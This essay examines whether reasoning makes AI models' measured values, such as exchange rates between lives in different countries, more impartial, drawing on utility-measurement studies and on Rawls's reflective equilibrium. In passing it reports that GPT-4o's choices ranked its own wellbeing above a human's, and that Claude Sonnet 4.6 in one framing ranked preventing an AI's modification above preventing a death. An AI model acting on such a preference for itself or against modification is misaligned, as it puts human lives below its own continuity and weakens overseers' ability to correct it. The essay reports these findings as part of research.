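# Does reasoning make the measured values of AI models more impartial?

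## How impartiality is measured in models

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People now ask these models about medicine, law and money, and the answers sometimes favour one person over another. Researchers therefore want to know what the answers favour when goods conflict, and in particular whether they give equal weight to people of different countries, races, sexes and religions. They ask a model many questions and infer a preference from its answers. This inferred preference is a *measured value*, which summarises the answers but does not yet explain them.

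Most recent models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In some measurements, models value different groups more equally after reasoning, while in others their valuations stay the same or become less equal. Whether such a shift is a change in the model's values depends a good deal on what the researchers asked and how they turned the answers into numbers.

### Forced choices, with reasoning on and off

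The basic instrument is the *forced choice*, a question that allows only two answers, A or B. A choice between two options needs no shared scale. Ratings from 1 to 10 would be simpler to collect, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) points out that models apply absolute scales inconsistently.

A model's *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, is the text it writes before its answer. With *reasoning on*, the model writes this trace before choosing A or B, and with *reasoning off*, it chooses immediately. Some models have a built-in switch for reasoning. For others, researchers add an instruction to explain before choosing, which changes the wording of the question as well as whether the model reasons.

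For the comparison to mean much, the model has to be the same one both times, down to its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge the credibility of sources, shows the practice. It compares the two modes on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and on Qwen3 32B, all of which have a switch, and leaves out OLMo 3.1, whose "Think" and "Instruct" variants are two separate sets of weights. A difference between the OLMo variants could come from their training, and the reasoning text might have nothing to do with it. (In that study the models' main weakness, a failure to notice impossible statistics in a source, was there in both modes.)

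### Equal treatment, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm

"Impartial" covers at least two different things, and people often confuse both with something else.

*Equal treatment* means that a judgment stays the same when only a person's group changes. Suppose a researcher gives a model a patient's file and asks whether the patient should get a hospital's last ventilator. The researcher then submits the same file with "Kenyan" changed to "Canadian". Two prompts that differ only in a protected trait are a *counterfactual pair*, and the pair has *flipped* if the answers differ. A model that treats groups equally produces few flips.

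*Impartial beneficence* means giving everyone's welfare the same weight, including that of strangers, even when this requires personal sacrifice. For example, a user who has saved $5,000 might ask a model whether to spend it on a family holiday or on malaria nets for children abroad. A model high in impartial beneficence tends to recommend the nets.

*Instrumental harm* is the willingness to harm some people to help more people. The standard example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. People have mistaken approval of the killing for impartiality because one argument for killing the visitor is that every life counts the same. But someone can count every life the same and still believe it is wrong to use a person as a means of saving others. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire for people, scores beneficence and harm separately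 for this reason.

A model can change on any of these measures without changing on the others. It might show perfectly equal treatment by answering every counterfactual pair identically, but very little impartial beneficence because it advises each user, whatever their nationality, to put their own children first. Or it might, after reasoning, start to approve of the surgeon's plan while still preferring that the five patients be of a particular nationality. A report that reasoning makes a model "more utilitarian" is therefore of limited use unless the reader knows which questions the researchers asked.

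### From choices to an exchange rate

The best-known measure of impartiality is the *exchange rate*, the number of lives in country B that a model's choices treat as equal to one life in country A. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues introduced it in *Utility Engineering* in February 2025. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation.

Researchers start with a list of short outcomes, each in effect "N units of X", such as saving the lives of a certain number of people from a certain country. They show the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B and presented as observations about the world. They ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tell the model to reply with one letter. They repeat this ten times for each order of the pair, and use the share of the twenty replies that favour an outcome as the probability that the model prefers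 it.

Each question needs to be asked with the options in both orders because a model can favor a letter regardless of what it stands for. When GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, chose between $3,000 and a car, it replied "A" whichever came first. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was $1,000, it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models express indifference by always picking the same letter when the format doesn't allow a tie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this with "B". Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split, which improved the fit of the later steps across a wide range of models.

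Asking about every pair in a set of 500 outcomes would mean comparing 124,750 pairs, so the group sampled 8,965, mostly pairs whose ranking was still uncertain.

Next comes the statistical model. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies the same procedure to questions of educational theory, traces it to L. L. Thurstone's "law of comparative judgment" of 1927. In a Thurstonian model, an outcome has no single fixed utility. Its utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². On each occasion the outcome with the higher draw wins, so that

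P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, that is, the share of the curve lying below a given point. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the square root is 1 and the model should choose A in Φ(1), or 84%, of cases. Fitting means searching for the values of μ and σ whose predicted percentages come closest to the observed ones. For GPT-4o the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices in pairs that the fit had not used. For a simulated respondent that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%.

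The Thurstonian model fits well, but its assumption of one score per outcome plus noise is probably too simple. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that AI models' choices were significantly more intransitive than any noise model of this family could produce (p < 0.01), for every combination of model and dataset. Inconsistencies that the Thurstonian model treats as noise may come from the AI model using more than one ranking.

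The step from utilities to lives requires a curve. For each group X, Mazeika and colleagues plot the fitted utility against the number of lives N and fit

U(N) = a·ln N + b

The intercept b is the utility of a single life, since ln 1 = 0. The slope a measures how much the number of lives matters. Each doubling of N adds the same utility, a·ln 2, whether from 1 to 2 or 500 to 1,000. The analysis excludes groups whose curve fits badly (a mean squared error above 0.05).

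An exchange rate then comes from setting two curves equal. If one life in country A is worth as much as N lives in country B, then bA = aB·ln N + bB, and solving for N gives the rate. When both countries have the same slope a, the rate is simply

N = exp((bA − bB) / a)

and it holds for any starting number. When the slopes differ, the answer depends on whether one starts from a single life or from a thousand, and on which country one starts from. Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparison in both directions, so that the rate from A to B is the reciprocal of the rate from B to A, and then express everything relative to one reference country.

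### What the rates have looked like

OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4o, but people still quote the model's 2025 results. With Japan as the reference, GPT-4o's choices implied a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. From most to least valued, the order was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the comparison of religions, the rate was about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. In a separate test that used years of healthy life for particular individuals, GPT-4o's choices ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, a result that bears more on impartial beneficence than on equal treatment. Mazeika and colleagues add that when someone asks the same model directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, the answer may be no.

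Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request and changed the option labels, and the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. However, in the version of the paper for the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, they acknowledge that each outcome is an observation against a background that the question doesn't state. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured, for example, will assign little value to news of a cure. Something similar may affect news about lives saved in different countries, and outside researchers who reran the tests with reworded prompts got quite different rates.

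The most thorough later measurement is further reason to distrust any single figure. Trhlik and colleagues asked five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, to choose between 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions. They presented the same choices in five settings: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The models could write up to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) before choosing. The broad ranking of outcomes was similar across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates varied widely. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing a modification of an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven regions.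 It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

These rates are ratios of fitted utilities, with "no change" set at zero, whereas Mazeika and colleagues read ratios of lives off a log curve. The 2.47 is therefore not directly comparable with GPT-4o's tenfold gap. It also measures how far a rate moves between settings, not how far the rate is from 1. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that answered immediately and found the same qualitative patterns, so the dependence on the setting does not come from the written reasoning alone.

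### Two ways for a rate to approach 1

A rate of exactly 1 means that the choices imply equal value for lives in both countries. Movement towards 1 may reflect growing equality, but the formula allows another explanation, which invented numbers can illustrate.

Suppose one life in country A has a utility 3 points above one life in country B, and the slope a is 1. The rate is exp(3), so one life in A counts as much as about 20 in B. If the gap shrinks to 0.2 while the slope stays at 1, the rate falls to exp(0.2), or about 1.2. Most people think of this kind of change when they hear that a model has become more impartial.

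If the slope a rises from 3 to 15 instead, while the gap stays at 3, the rate falls from exp(1), about 2.7, to exp(0.2), the same 1.2 as before, even though the utilities of a single life in A and in B still differ by 3. The last column of the table gives the chance that the model picks country A when both options save the same number of people, assuming the two variances add to 1.

| Gap (bA − bB) | Slope a | Lives in B equal to one life in A | Chance of choosing A at equal numbers |
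|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 20.1 | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 58% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 15 | 1.2 | 99.9% |

The second and fourth rows have the same exchange rate but describe very different models. Nationality hardly affects the choices in the second row. The model in the fourth row saves the larger group whenever it is more than about a fifth larger, and breaks ties by nationality, favouring country A almost every time. This is much better than letting twenty people die to save one, but the model would still fail almost every counterfactual pair with equal numbers. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to report the gap and the slope separately, or publish the choices at equal numbers.

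Some indirect evidence suggests that reasoning makes models attend more to amounts, which could raise the slope. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took outcomes from the list of Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most of whatever makes the outcome good. It tested 100 of these sets against 30 fixed comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair, and plotted curves of how often a model chose each version. A coherent model should choose a higher version at least as often as a lower one. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models, met that standard on 25.3% of the curves with reasoning off and 58.2% with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 54.1% to 74.3%, and the standard GPT-5.4 from 41.3% to 58.6%.

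So with reasoning on, the choices follow "more of the good" more reliably, as we would expect if a were larger. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Ajayi and colleagues mostly varied the quality of an outcome rather than a head count. Their score also registers only whether a curve ever dips, so it gives little information about how steep the curve is, and they measured no exchange rates.

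If reasoning only makes a model's choices more consistent, the rate stays the same, because the gap and the slope grow in proportion relative to the noise. For example, a gap of 6 with a slope of 2 gives the same rate of 20 as a gap of 3 with a slope of 1. Reasoning often does make choices more consistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a chain of thought generally made the choices of small models more deterministic, and for Qwen 3 8B the parameter that measures this roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.61.

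In the same experiments, reasoning also increased or reversed the models' bias towards one answer position, A or B. On the study's scale, where 0 means no bias, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.17 to 2.63, Gemma 2 9B from 0.72 to 2.13, Ministral 3 8B from 0.38 to 1.52 and Qwen 3 8B from 0.31 to −1.14. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that habitually answers "A" is counted as split 50–50. A model whose position bias grows with reasoning may therefore look more indifferent between two groups it already valued similarly, without valuing them any more equally. These are small models, and Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer as models grow, so the problem may be milder in frontier models, though this would need to be checked.

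### The remark that opened the dispute

*Utility Engineering* drew a lot of criticism online, some of it aimed at the idea that a model has one set of utilities. In reply, Mazeika conceded that the models have no single utility function and said the group planned to add a result to the paper showing that reasoning tokens bring the exchange rates "much closer to 1". Mazeika suggested that the results without and with reasoning could be thought of as "system 1 vs system 2 values", using psychology's terms for fast, intuitive judgment and slow, deliberate judgment. Mazeika did not take the shift as a sign that the utilities were meaningless. On this account, how highly a model rates a state of the world depends on how much computation it can use to consider it.

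The NeurIPS version of the paper contains GPT-4o's exchange rates for countries, individuals and religions in its appendices, but no rates measured with reasoning on. The remark is therefore an author's statement about unpublished results. It leaves out which models the group tested, how far the rates moved, and whether the gap narrowed or the slope rose.

Other people soon restated Mazeika's claim more strongly, saying that the whole effect disappears once a model reasons. If the ratio fell from ten American lives per Japanese life to two, it would be much closer to 1, but the model would still value a Japanese life twice as much as an American one.

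If the gap itself does narrow when a model reasons, there are three possible explanations. Reasoning may reveal values that the model already holds but that a quick answer obscures. It may instead construct the values as the model writes, so that a different line of thought could have produced different ones. Or the model may be performing, in that its reasoning brings up norms of equality its developers trained it to display and its answer follows them, regardless of what it would choose if those norms did not come up.

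## The view that reasoning reveals existing values

According to the first of these explanations, a quick answer is an unreliable report of values the model already has. People's quick judgments can be unreliable in the same way. Most English speakers who read "The old man the boat" quickly take it for a mistake, then see that "man" is the verb and the sentence is fine. They already knew the relevant rule of English but failed to apply it on the first reading.

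Moral judgments can go wrong in a similar way. A juror might feel certain after a long day that the defendant is guilty, then realise the next morning that most of that certainty came from the defendant's accent. If the juror then votes to acquit, we would naturally say that the juror cared about evidence all along and briefly lost sight of it.

The same argument applies to models. With reasoning off, a model has to output its letter immediately after reading the two outcomes, using a fixed amount of computation. The name of a country might influence the choice before the model has identified how else the options differ. With reasoning on, the model can write down both numbers of lives, identify nationality as the only difference, and apply a rule about nationality that it follows reliably elsewhere. Mazeika's comparison with "system 1" and "system 2" fits this explanation well.

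The argument succeeds only if the model held the value before it began to reason and something identifiable kept that value out of the quick answer. Philosophers have debated the human version of both conditions since the 1950s, mostly in connection with the method of reflective equilibrium.

### Reflective equilibrium

*Reflective equilibrium* is the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The philosopher John Rawls set out most of the procedure in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) and named the state in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999).

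The procedure starts from what Rawls calls *considered judgments*, which must meet several conditions. In the 1951 version, the judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked into the facts and heard every side, and must feel certain. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases. The judge also must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because such a verdict would not be a fair test of that principle. *A Theory of Justice* has a shorter list of conditions and describes considered judgments as those most likely to display our moral capacities "without distortion".

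Neither a model's quick answers nor its reasoned ones clearly meet the 1951 conditions. Quick answers fail because no inquiry comes before them. Reasoned answers often fail because the model has consciously applied a principle, or done the nearest thing a model can do, as when a trace states that all lives have equal value and the model then picks an option accordingly. Such an answer is much stronger evidence that the model can use the principle than that the principle guided its earlier judgments.

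Once the person has a set of judgments, they look for principles that would have led to the same verdicts if someone had simply applied them. The first principles they try rarely fit every judgment, so they revise either the principle or the judgment until no conflict remains. In Rawls's 1951 example, competent people often blame others for character traits that those others could not have avoided. When someone points out the rule that nobody deserves condemnation for such a trait, many of them decide that the blame was the mistake. Rawls adds that it is desirable, though not essential, to find out what caused the mistaken judgment, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias. Anyone who thinks that reasoning reveals existing values does need to find the cause, because otherwise they cannot tell whether a judgment has been corrected or has merely changed.

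*A Theory of Justice* distinguishes two versions of the method. In the narrow version, a person considers only principles that roughly match the judgments they already have, and ends up with their existing sense of justice, with some irregularities smoothed out. In the wide version, the person considers every plausible principle and the arguments for it, and their sense of justice may change radically.

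Norman Daniels developed the wide version in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). He objected that nobody can justify a moral theory made up only of judgments and principles without claiming some special authority for the judgments. He therefore added a third set of beliefs, called background theories, such as a theory of personal identity or of the role of morality in society. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard University course handout, points out that this third set soon grows to include most of philosophy.

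Daniels also requires some independence between the sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains why. Someone might believe that nobody should be very badly off, adopt a principle of justice on that basis, and then defend the principle with a theory of free will that they accept only because it implies the original belief. The theory adds no support to the principle, because both rest on the same judgment.

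A case about nationality shows the steps. Two ferries are sinking, one with 40 Norwegian passengers and the other with 40 Filipino passengers. A coastguard officer has one helicopter and immediately chooses to save the Norwegians. The same officer is sure that a doctor would be wrong to treat a Norwegian before an equally sick Filipino because of nationality, and accepts the principle that people in equal need have an equal claim to help. This principle fits the officer's judgment about the doctor but conflicts with the choice of ferry.

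The officer could rewrite the principle so that nationality breaks ties, but that would also let the doctor break ties by nationality, which still seems plainly wrong. So the officer asks where the first answer came from and realises that Norwegian passengers were easier to picture, which is no reason to save them. This explanation also satisfies Daniels's constraint, since the officer's grounds for believing it come from psychology and don't depend on views about nationality. The officer drops the preference and tosses a coin. Rawls's 1951 principles support the same result. Under them, claims rank by need, the number of letters in a person's surname is irrelevant, and when equal claims cannot all succeed, people should settle the matter by chance, for example by drawing the highest card.

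### Describing a view or deciding on one

The officer began with two conflicting attitudes and ended with one of them, so saying that the officer made a decision is as natural as saying that the officer cared about need all along.

In *Rawls on Justification* (2002), T. M. Scanlon distinguishes two interpretations of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. On the *descriptive* interpretation, it is a way of characterising the conception of justice that a person already has, which Rawls compares to writing a grammar for a language that someone already speaks. On the *deliberative* interpretation, it is a way of working out what to believe about justice. Both interpretations exclude hasty judgments, the descriptive one because haste hides what the person thinks and the deliberative one because haste makes the person more likely to be wrong.

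The descriptive interpretation is the one that supports the revealing view, and Scanlon gives it a strong and a weak form. The strong form assumes that people have a settled disposition to respond to moral questions systematically, and that it determines their answers except when fear, self-interest, haste or fatigue interferes. The weak form treats the disposition as a hypothesis, which an observer tests by screening out those factors and checking whether the remaining answers show a regular pattern. The weak form suits research on models because researchers can test the hypothesis by experiment without assuming anything about what is inside the model.

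Scanlon nevertheless thinks the deliberative interpretation comes first. An observer who only describes a person's considered judgments has to treat them as fixed data and choose whichever principle fits the most of them. Rawls, however, allows people to change a judgment once they see which principle lies behind it. Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, quotes a passage from the 1971 edition in which Rawls says that people may want to do so even when the principles fit their judgments perfectly.

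The revealing view has a hard case when someone's choices fit a rule perfectly and the person then rejects the rule. Imagine a second officer who always favours Norwegians, at sea and in hospitals, but is appalled on seeing the rule "Norwegians first" on paper. The officer's earlier answers were accurate reports of the officer's view, with no slip for reflection to correct, so the view itself has changed.

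The revealing view therefore cannot explain every change that reflection causes. It best fits the narrow version of the method, where the answers that change were already inconsistent with the rest. When a model's answers all change together, the deliberative interpretation fits better. Rawls leaves open whether a person's starting judgments, or the course of their reflection, affect the judgments they end up with.

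### Why less noise is not enough

In the simplest version of this view, quick answers are noisy and reasoning removes the noise. Exchange rates are a good test of this idea because greater consistency alone should not change them.

Suppose reasoning divides the noise in the Thurstonian model by some factor k and leaves the mean utilities alone. The choices then change exactly as they would if the noise stayed the same and every utility grew by the factor k. The slope a becomes k·a and each intercept b becomes k·b, so the new exchange rate is

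N = exp((k·bA − k·bB) / (k·a)) = exp((bA − bB) / a)

and k cancels. The rate marks the point at which the model is indifferent. Noise makes choices on either side of that point less decisive, but it does not move the point. This remains true when some outcomes are noisier than others, because in this model the chance is 50% exactly when the two means are equal.

With invented numbers, for a model that values one life in country A as much as ten in country B:

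| Noise | Exchange rate | Chance of choosing A, one life each | Chance of choosing one life in A over 20 in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 69% | 44% |
| Halved | 10 | 84% | 38% |
| Quartered | 10 | 98% | 27% |

The third column shows that when the numbers of lives are equal, a model with less noise favours country A more often, because the noise had partly hidden its preference. If reasoning only removes noise, it should therefore make unequal treatment easier to see. A fitted rate could still shift a little, since twenty answers per pair give a rough estimate and the log curve never fits perfectly, but there is no reason to expect it to move towards equality.

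So if reasoning reveals an equal valuation, quick answers must contain a systematic error, one that pushes them in a particular direction. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use a formula that keeps noise and push apart. They gave models choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and fitted

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τ·ΔU + c)))

where ΔU is the difference in value, τ is how closely choices follow that difference, and c is a constant lean towards one option (they write it as b).

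The same formula can describe choices between lives. Suppose a model values all lives equally, so ΔU is zero when the numbers are equal, but the name of country A adds a bias of c = 2 towards A. The model then picks A in 88% of these ties. Suppose it also treats one life in A like ten in B. If reasoning makes τ four times as large, the model looks much more impartial because this exchange rate falls from 10 to about 1.8, but it still picks A in 88% of ties because τ multiplies a ΔU of zero. If reasoning instead cuts c from 2 to 0.2, the exchange rate falls to about 1.3 and the model picks A in 55% of ties. Only the second change removes most of the bias, as reasoning must do if it reveals that the model already valued lives equally.

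The lean c and the gap bA − bB each add a fixed amount whenever country A is one of the options, so choices between lives cannot show whether that amount is an error or a value. A defender of the revealing view cannot settle the question by pointing to the reasoned answer, since the view is supposed to explain that answer. Daniels's demand for independence applies here too. One way to meet it would be to ask the model questions that involve no values, such as which of two sentences is longer. If the model leans towards country A there as well, it is probably reacting to the country's name, but a lean that appears only when lives are at stake is much harder to dismiss as an error.

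Systematic errors that look like values do occur in other settings. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, note that a player in a repeated game may seem selfish only because it fails to plan ahead. Their method estimates two sets of numbers from a model's choices in three games about shared resources and collective risk, in which the same preferences should lead to different moves. The first set describes the model's preferences for its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and a good environmental outcome. The second describes how imperfectly it chooses, including how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, and how often it repeats its last move or picks at random.

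Preferences that Abels and colleagues inferred from standard questionnaires and allocation tasks did not consistently predict play in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. This modestly supports the idea that models have preferences that direct questions miss. Abels and colleagues compared games, models and 24 assigned personas, but not levels of reasoning. Running their method on one model with reasoning on and off would be a good test of the revealing view. If that view is right, reasoning should change the estimates of how imperfectly the model chooses, but not the estimates of what it wants.

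Tak and colleagues compare models with and without reasoning, and their results give mixed support to the view that reasoning reveals existing values. Models that reasoned complied more closely with four standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity (a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became larger. Reasoning could have removed errors that hid a settled preference. But when the model was prompted to feel mildly afraid, its reasoning led it to refuse every gamble. In both cases reasoning made the model follow a rule more strictly, and the prompt determined which rule.

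### Does reasoning find an order that was already there?

Ajayi and colleagues provide the best experimental support for the view that reasoning reveals existing values. They found that the three GPT-5.4 models' curves for graded outcomes reversed less often when the models reasoned.

Ajayi and colleagues also showed the models two versions from the same set side by side, such as a poor generator and an excellent one. With reasoning off, even the smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, picked the better version 95.8% of the time. Its choices followed this ranking less closely when it compared each version with an unrelated statement, and reasoning restored a good part of the ranking. This is what we would expect if the model already had the ranking but often failed to use it in a quick answer.

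Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning reveals existing values. They argue that if reasoning constructed coherence, it would help most on the topics where coherence was lowest, but it helped least on those topics. In the standard GPT-5.4, the share of curves without a reversal rose from 56% to 90% for outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion. However, their comparison of model sizes suggests the opposite. Nano was the least coherent of the three models and gained the most, about 33 percentage points against 17 for the standard model. The topic figures are also based on only four sets of outcomes about life and species and one about religion.

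The difference between topics may have another cause. People largely agree about which outcomes are better for living things but disagree about religion. A model that works out its answer from what people commonly write would become steadier on the first topic but stay unsteady on the second, even if it had no ranking of its own beforehand.

The gains also vary a lot between model families. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 76.0% to 80.1%, and Nemotron-3-Super from 71.9% to 74.0%. GLM-4.5-Hybrid, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. If reasoning reveals an order that is already present, GLM's higher score without reasoning is puzzling.

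Another weakness of the score is that a flat curve passes, because the only requirement is that the curve never falls. A model that rejects every version, from the worst to the best, in favour of the comparison statement therefore counts as perfectly coherent. Ajayi and colleagues separately tested for a rising trend. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant rising trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, from 86.1% to 76.8% in Nano, from 82.3% to 70.0% in Mini and from 77.2% to 66.3% in the standard model. Some of the improvement in the score may come from choices that became all-or-nothing, although the side-by-side results suggest that this does not explain all of it.

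Even a real gain in coherence would not show how old the values are. After only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%, against 79.5% for the finished model with reasoning off. Ajayi and colleagues scored the early version by a different method, so the comparison is rough, but most of the coherence seems to come from later training. This is compatible with the revealing view, which requires only that the values existed before the model began to reason. However, developers could have trained those values into the model only a few months earlier.

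Coherence also does not imply impartiality. Knowing that an excellent generator is better than a poor one does not show how a model compares Norwegians with Filipinos. A model can be completely consistent in ranking some nationalities above others. GPT-4o's choices, for example, were highly predictable and far from equal.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

If reflection brings out a settled disposition, people whose work involves a lot of reflection should give fairly steady answers. In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by changing the order in which professional philosophers and other participants read moral scenarios, such as one in which a person can save five people by causing the death of one. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles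 the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

The finding about principles is the bigger problem for reflective equilibrium. A philosopher in the study could have reached judgments and a principle that fit together well, but both might have been different if the scenarios had come in another order. A good fit between principle and judgments is therefore weak evidence that the philosopher held either one beforehand.

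In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a framing test, in which they described the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. They also made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers still showed order and framing effects, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced them.

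Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the wide version can account for results like these. Psychology is one of its background theories, so a person who learns about order effects can go through the cases again in a different order and discount judgments that change. Researchers do something similar for models when they present each pair of options in both orders, but then the researchers, not the model, correct the error. The model's own reasoning may not help, and in the small models discussed earlier it often worsened the bias towards one answer position.

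Defenders can also say that a short pause is nothing like reflective equilibrium. Scanlon stresses that Rawls regarded the equilibrium as an ideal that people never quite reach. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but it gives little support to claims about models. The reasoning a model writes before a forced choice is usually short too, so by this standard it would rarely count as reflection that reveals a settled view.

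A better reply is that Schwitzgebel and Cushman used dilemmas on which thoughtful people disagree, where we would expect small influences to matter. The order of the questions would change few philosophers' minds about whether a Norwegian's life is worth more than a Filipino's. Reflection may well stabilize judgments that a person's other beliefs strongly support, while leaving judgments about hard dilemmas as unstable as before. Experiments that record the same person's answer before and after thinking test this more directly.

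### Reflection need not end in impartiality

Suppose reasoning does reveal what an agent values. The agent's values might still be partial.

The entry conditions of reflective equilibrium partly obscure the possibility that reasoning reveals existing values. In 1951 Rawls required a competent judge to consider every interest in a dispute as carefully as if it were the judge's own, and excluded judgments from which the judge stood to gain. A procedure with those rules is likely to produce fairly impartial results whoever uses it. One worry, described in the Harvard University handout, is that excluding self-interested judgments unfairly biases the procedure against ethical egoism, the theory that people ought to pursue their own interests.

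Other entry conditions can have the opposite effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who also feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. If only confident judgments may enter the process, it will include the far-right commitments but not the faint pull.

Some philosophers also argue that certain kinds of partiality survive reflection because they are justified. *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (Svozil, 2026) surveys this debate, starting from a remark by the physicist Paul Dirac. Most people believe both that parents should make sacrifices to improve their children's prospects and that all children should have equal chances. These beliefs conflict because sacrifices that work give some children better chances than others. Both are considered judgments in Rawls's sense, and people have not given up either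 one after centuries of reflection.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a morality which demands impartiality everywhere alienates people from their own projects and relationships. In his best-known example, a man can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man first reasons that morality permits him to save his wife in situations of this kind, Williams says, he has had "one thought too many". The example challenges the idea that reasoning brings out what an agent really cares about, because the man would show his love for his wife more accurately by acting at once than by stopping to justify it.

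Samuel Scheffler takes a more moderate position. According to Svozil, he holds that special responsibilities to family and associates are real, but that justice limits them and they cannot always override impartial concerns. On this view, a mother may read to her own children every night but may not bribe an official to get them into a better school.

Eggleston suggests a way for someone to hold both partial feelings and impartial principles. Reflective equilibrium is a method of judging a moral theory by whether it is consistent with a person's intuitions. In Eggleston's "practical equilibrium", a theory also gains support if it would be good, by the theory's own standards, for the person to have those intuitions. Someone might believe that every child matters equally and that children do best when their parents love them more than other people's children. That person has no reason to give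 up either the impartial principle or the partial love.

Williams's and Scheffler's defences of partiality concern an agent's own children, friends or fellow citizens, so they apply to only some of what models do. GPT-4o has no nationality, so these defences give it no grounds for valuing Nigerians above Americans. They are more relevant to impartial beneficence. For example, a model that advises a user to spend savings on a family holiday may be respecting a kind of partiality that the user would endorse after long reflection.

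Someone could still endorse an unequal exchange rate after reflection, on other grounds. A person who gives priority to the worst off might think it more important to save someone who has had a hard life than someone who has had an easy one. If that person knew only the two people's countries, they might put a Nigerian life first on average. Someone could hold this principle consistently and confidently, whether or not it is a good one.

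If reasoning reveals the values a model already has, it should affect models differently, since models with different training presumably hold somewhat different values. It should move some models towards equality, leave others where they were, and make any model with firmly partial values more openly partial. If nearly every model moved towards equality, either they would all have to share the same hidden commitment to it, or the reasoning itself would have to contribute something.

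## The view that reasoning constructs values

On the constructing view, reasoning contributes to the result and perhaps produces most of it. Before anyone asks, the model has no settled rate at which it would trade Norwegian lives for Filipino ones. It works one out from the question and from what it writes before answering.

Psychologists have long held a similar view of people. Few of us have ever decided how many days of holiday we would give up for a shorter commute. If an employer offers the trade, we will come up with an answer, but it may depend on whether we think first of last summer's holiday or this morning's traffic. In the early 1990s, researchers including John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied such cases, in which people have to construct a preference because they don't already have one. Simon (2008) repeats a comparison from this literature, that preferences are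 more like architecture than archaeology, meaning that people build them rather than uncover them. Simon adds that people also change their preferences while they are deciding.

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." On the revealing view, a model is like the first umpire, who reports something real but may see it badly, while on the constructing view it is like the third, whose call makes the pitch a ball or a strike.

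### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The best evidence for the third umpire comes from *preference reversal*, which Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, produced with pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. On average it pays 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95.
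- The risky bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average it pays 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

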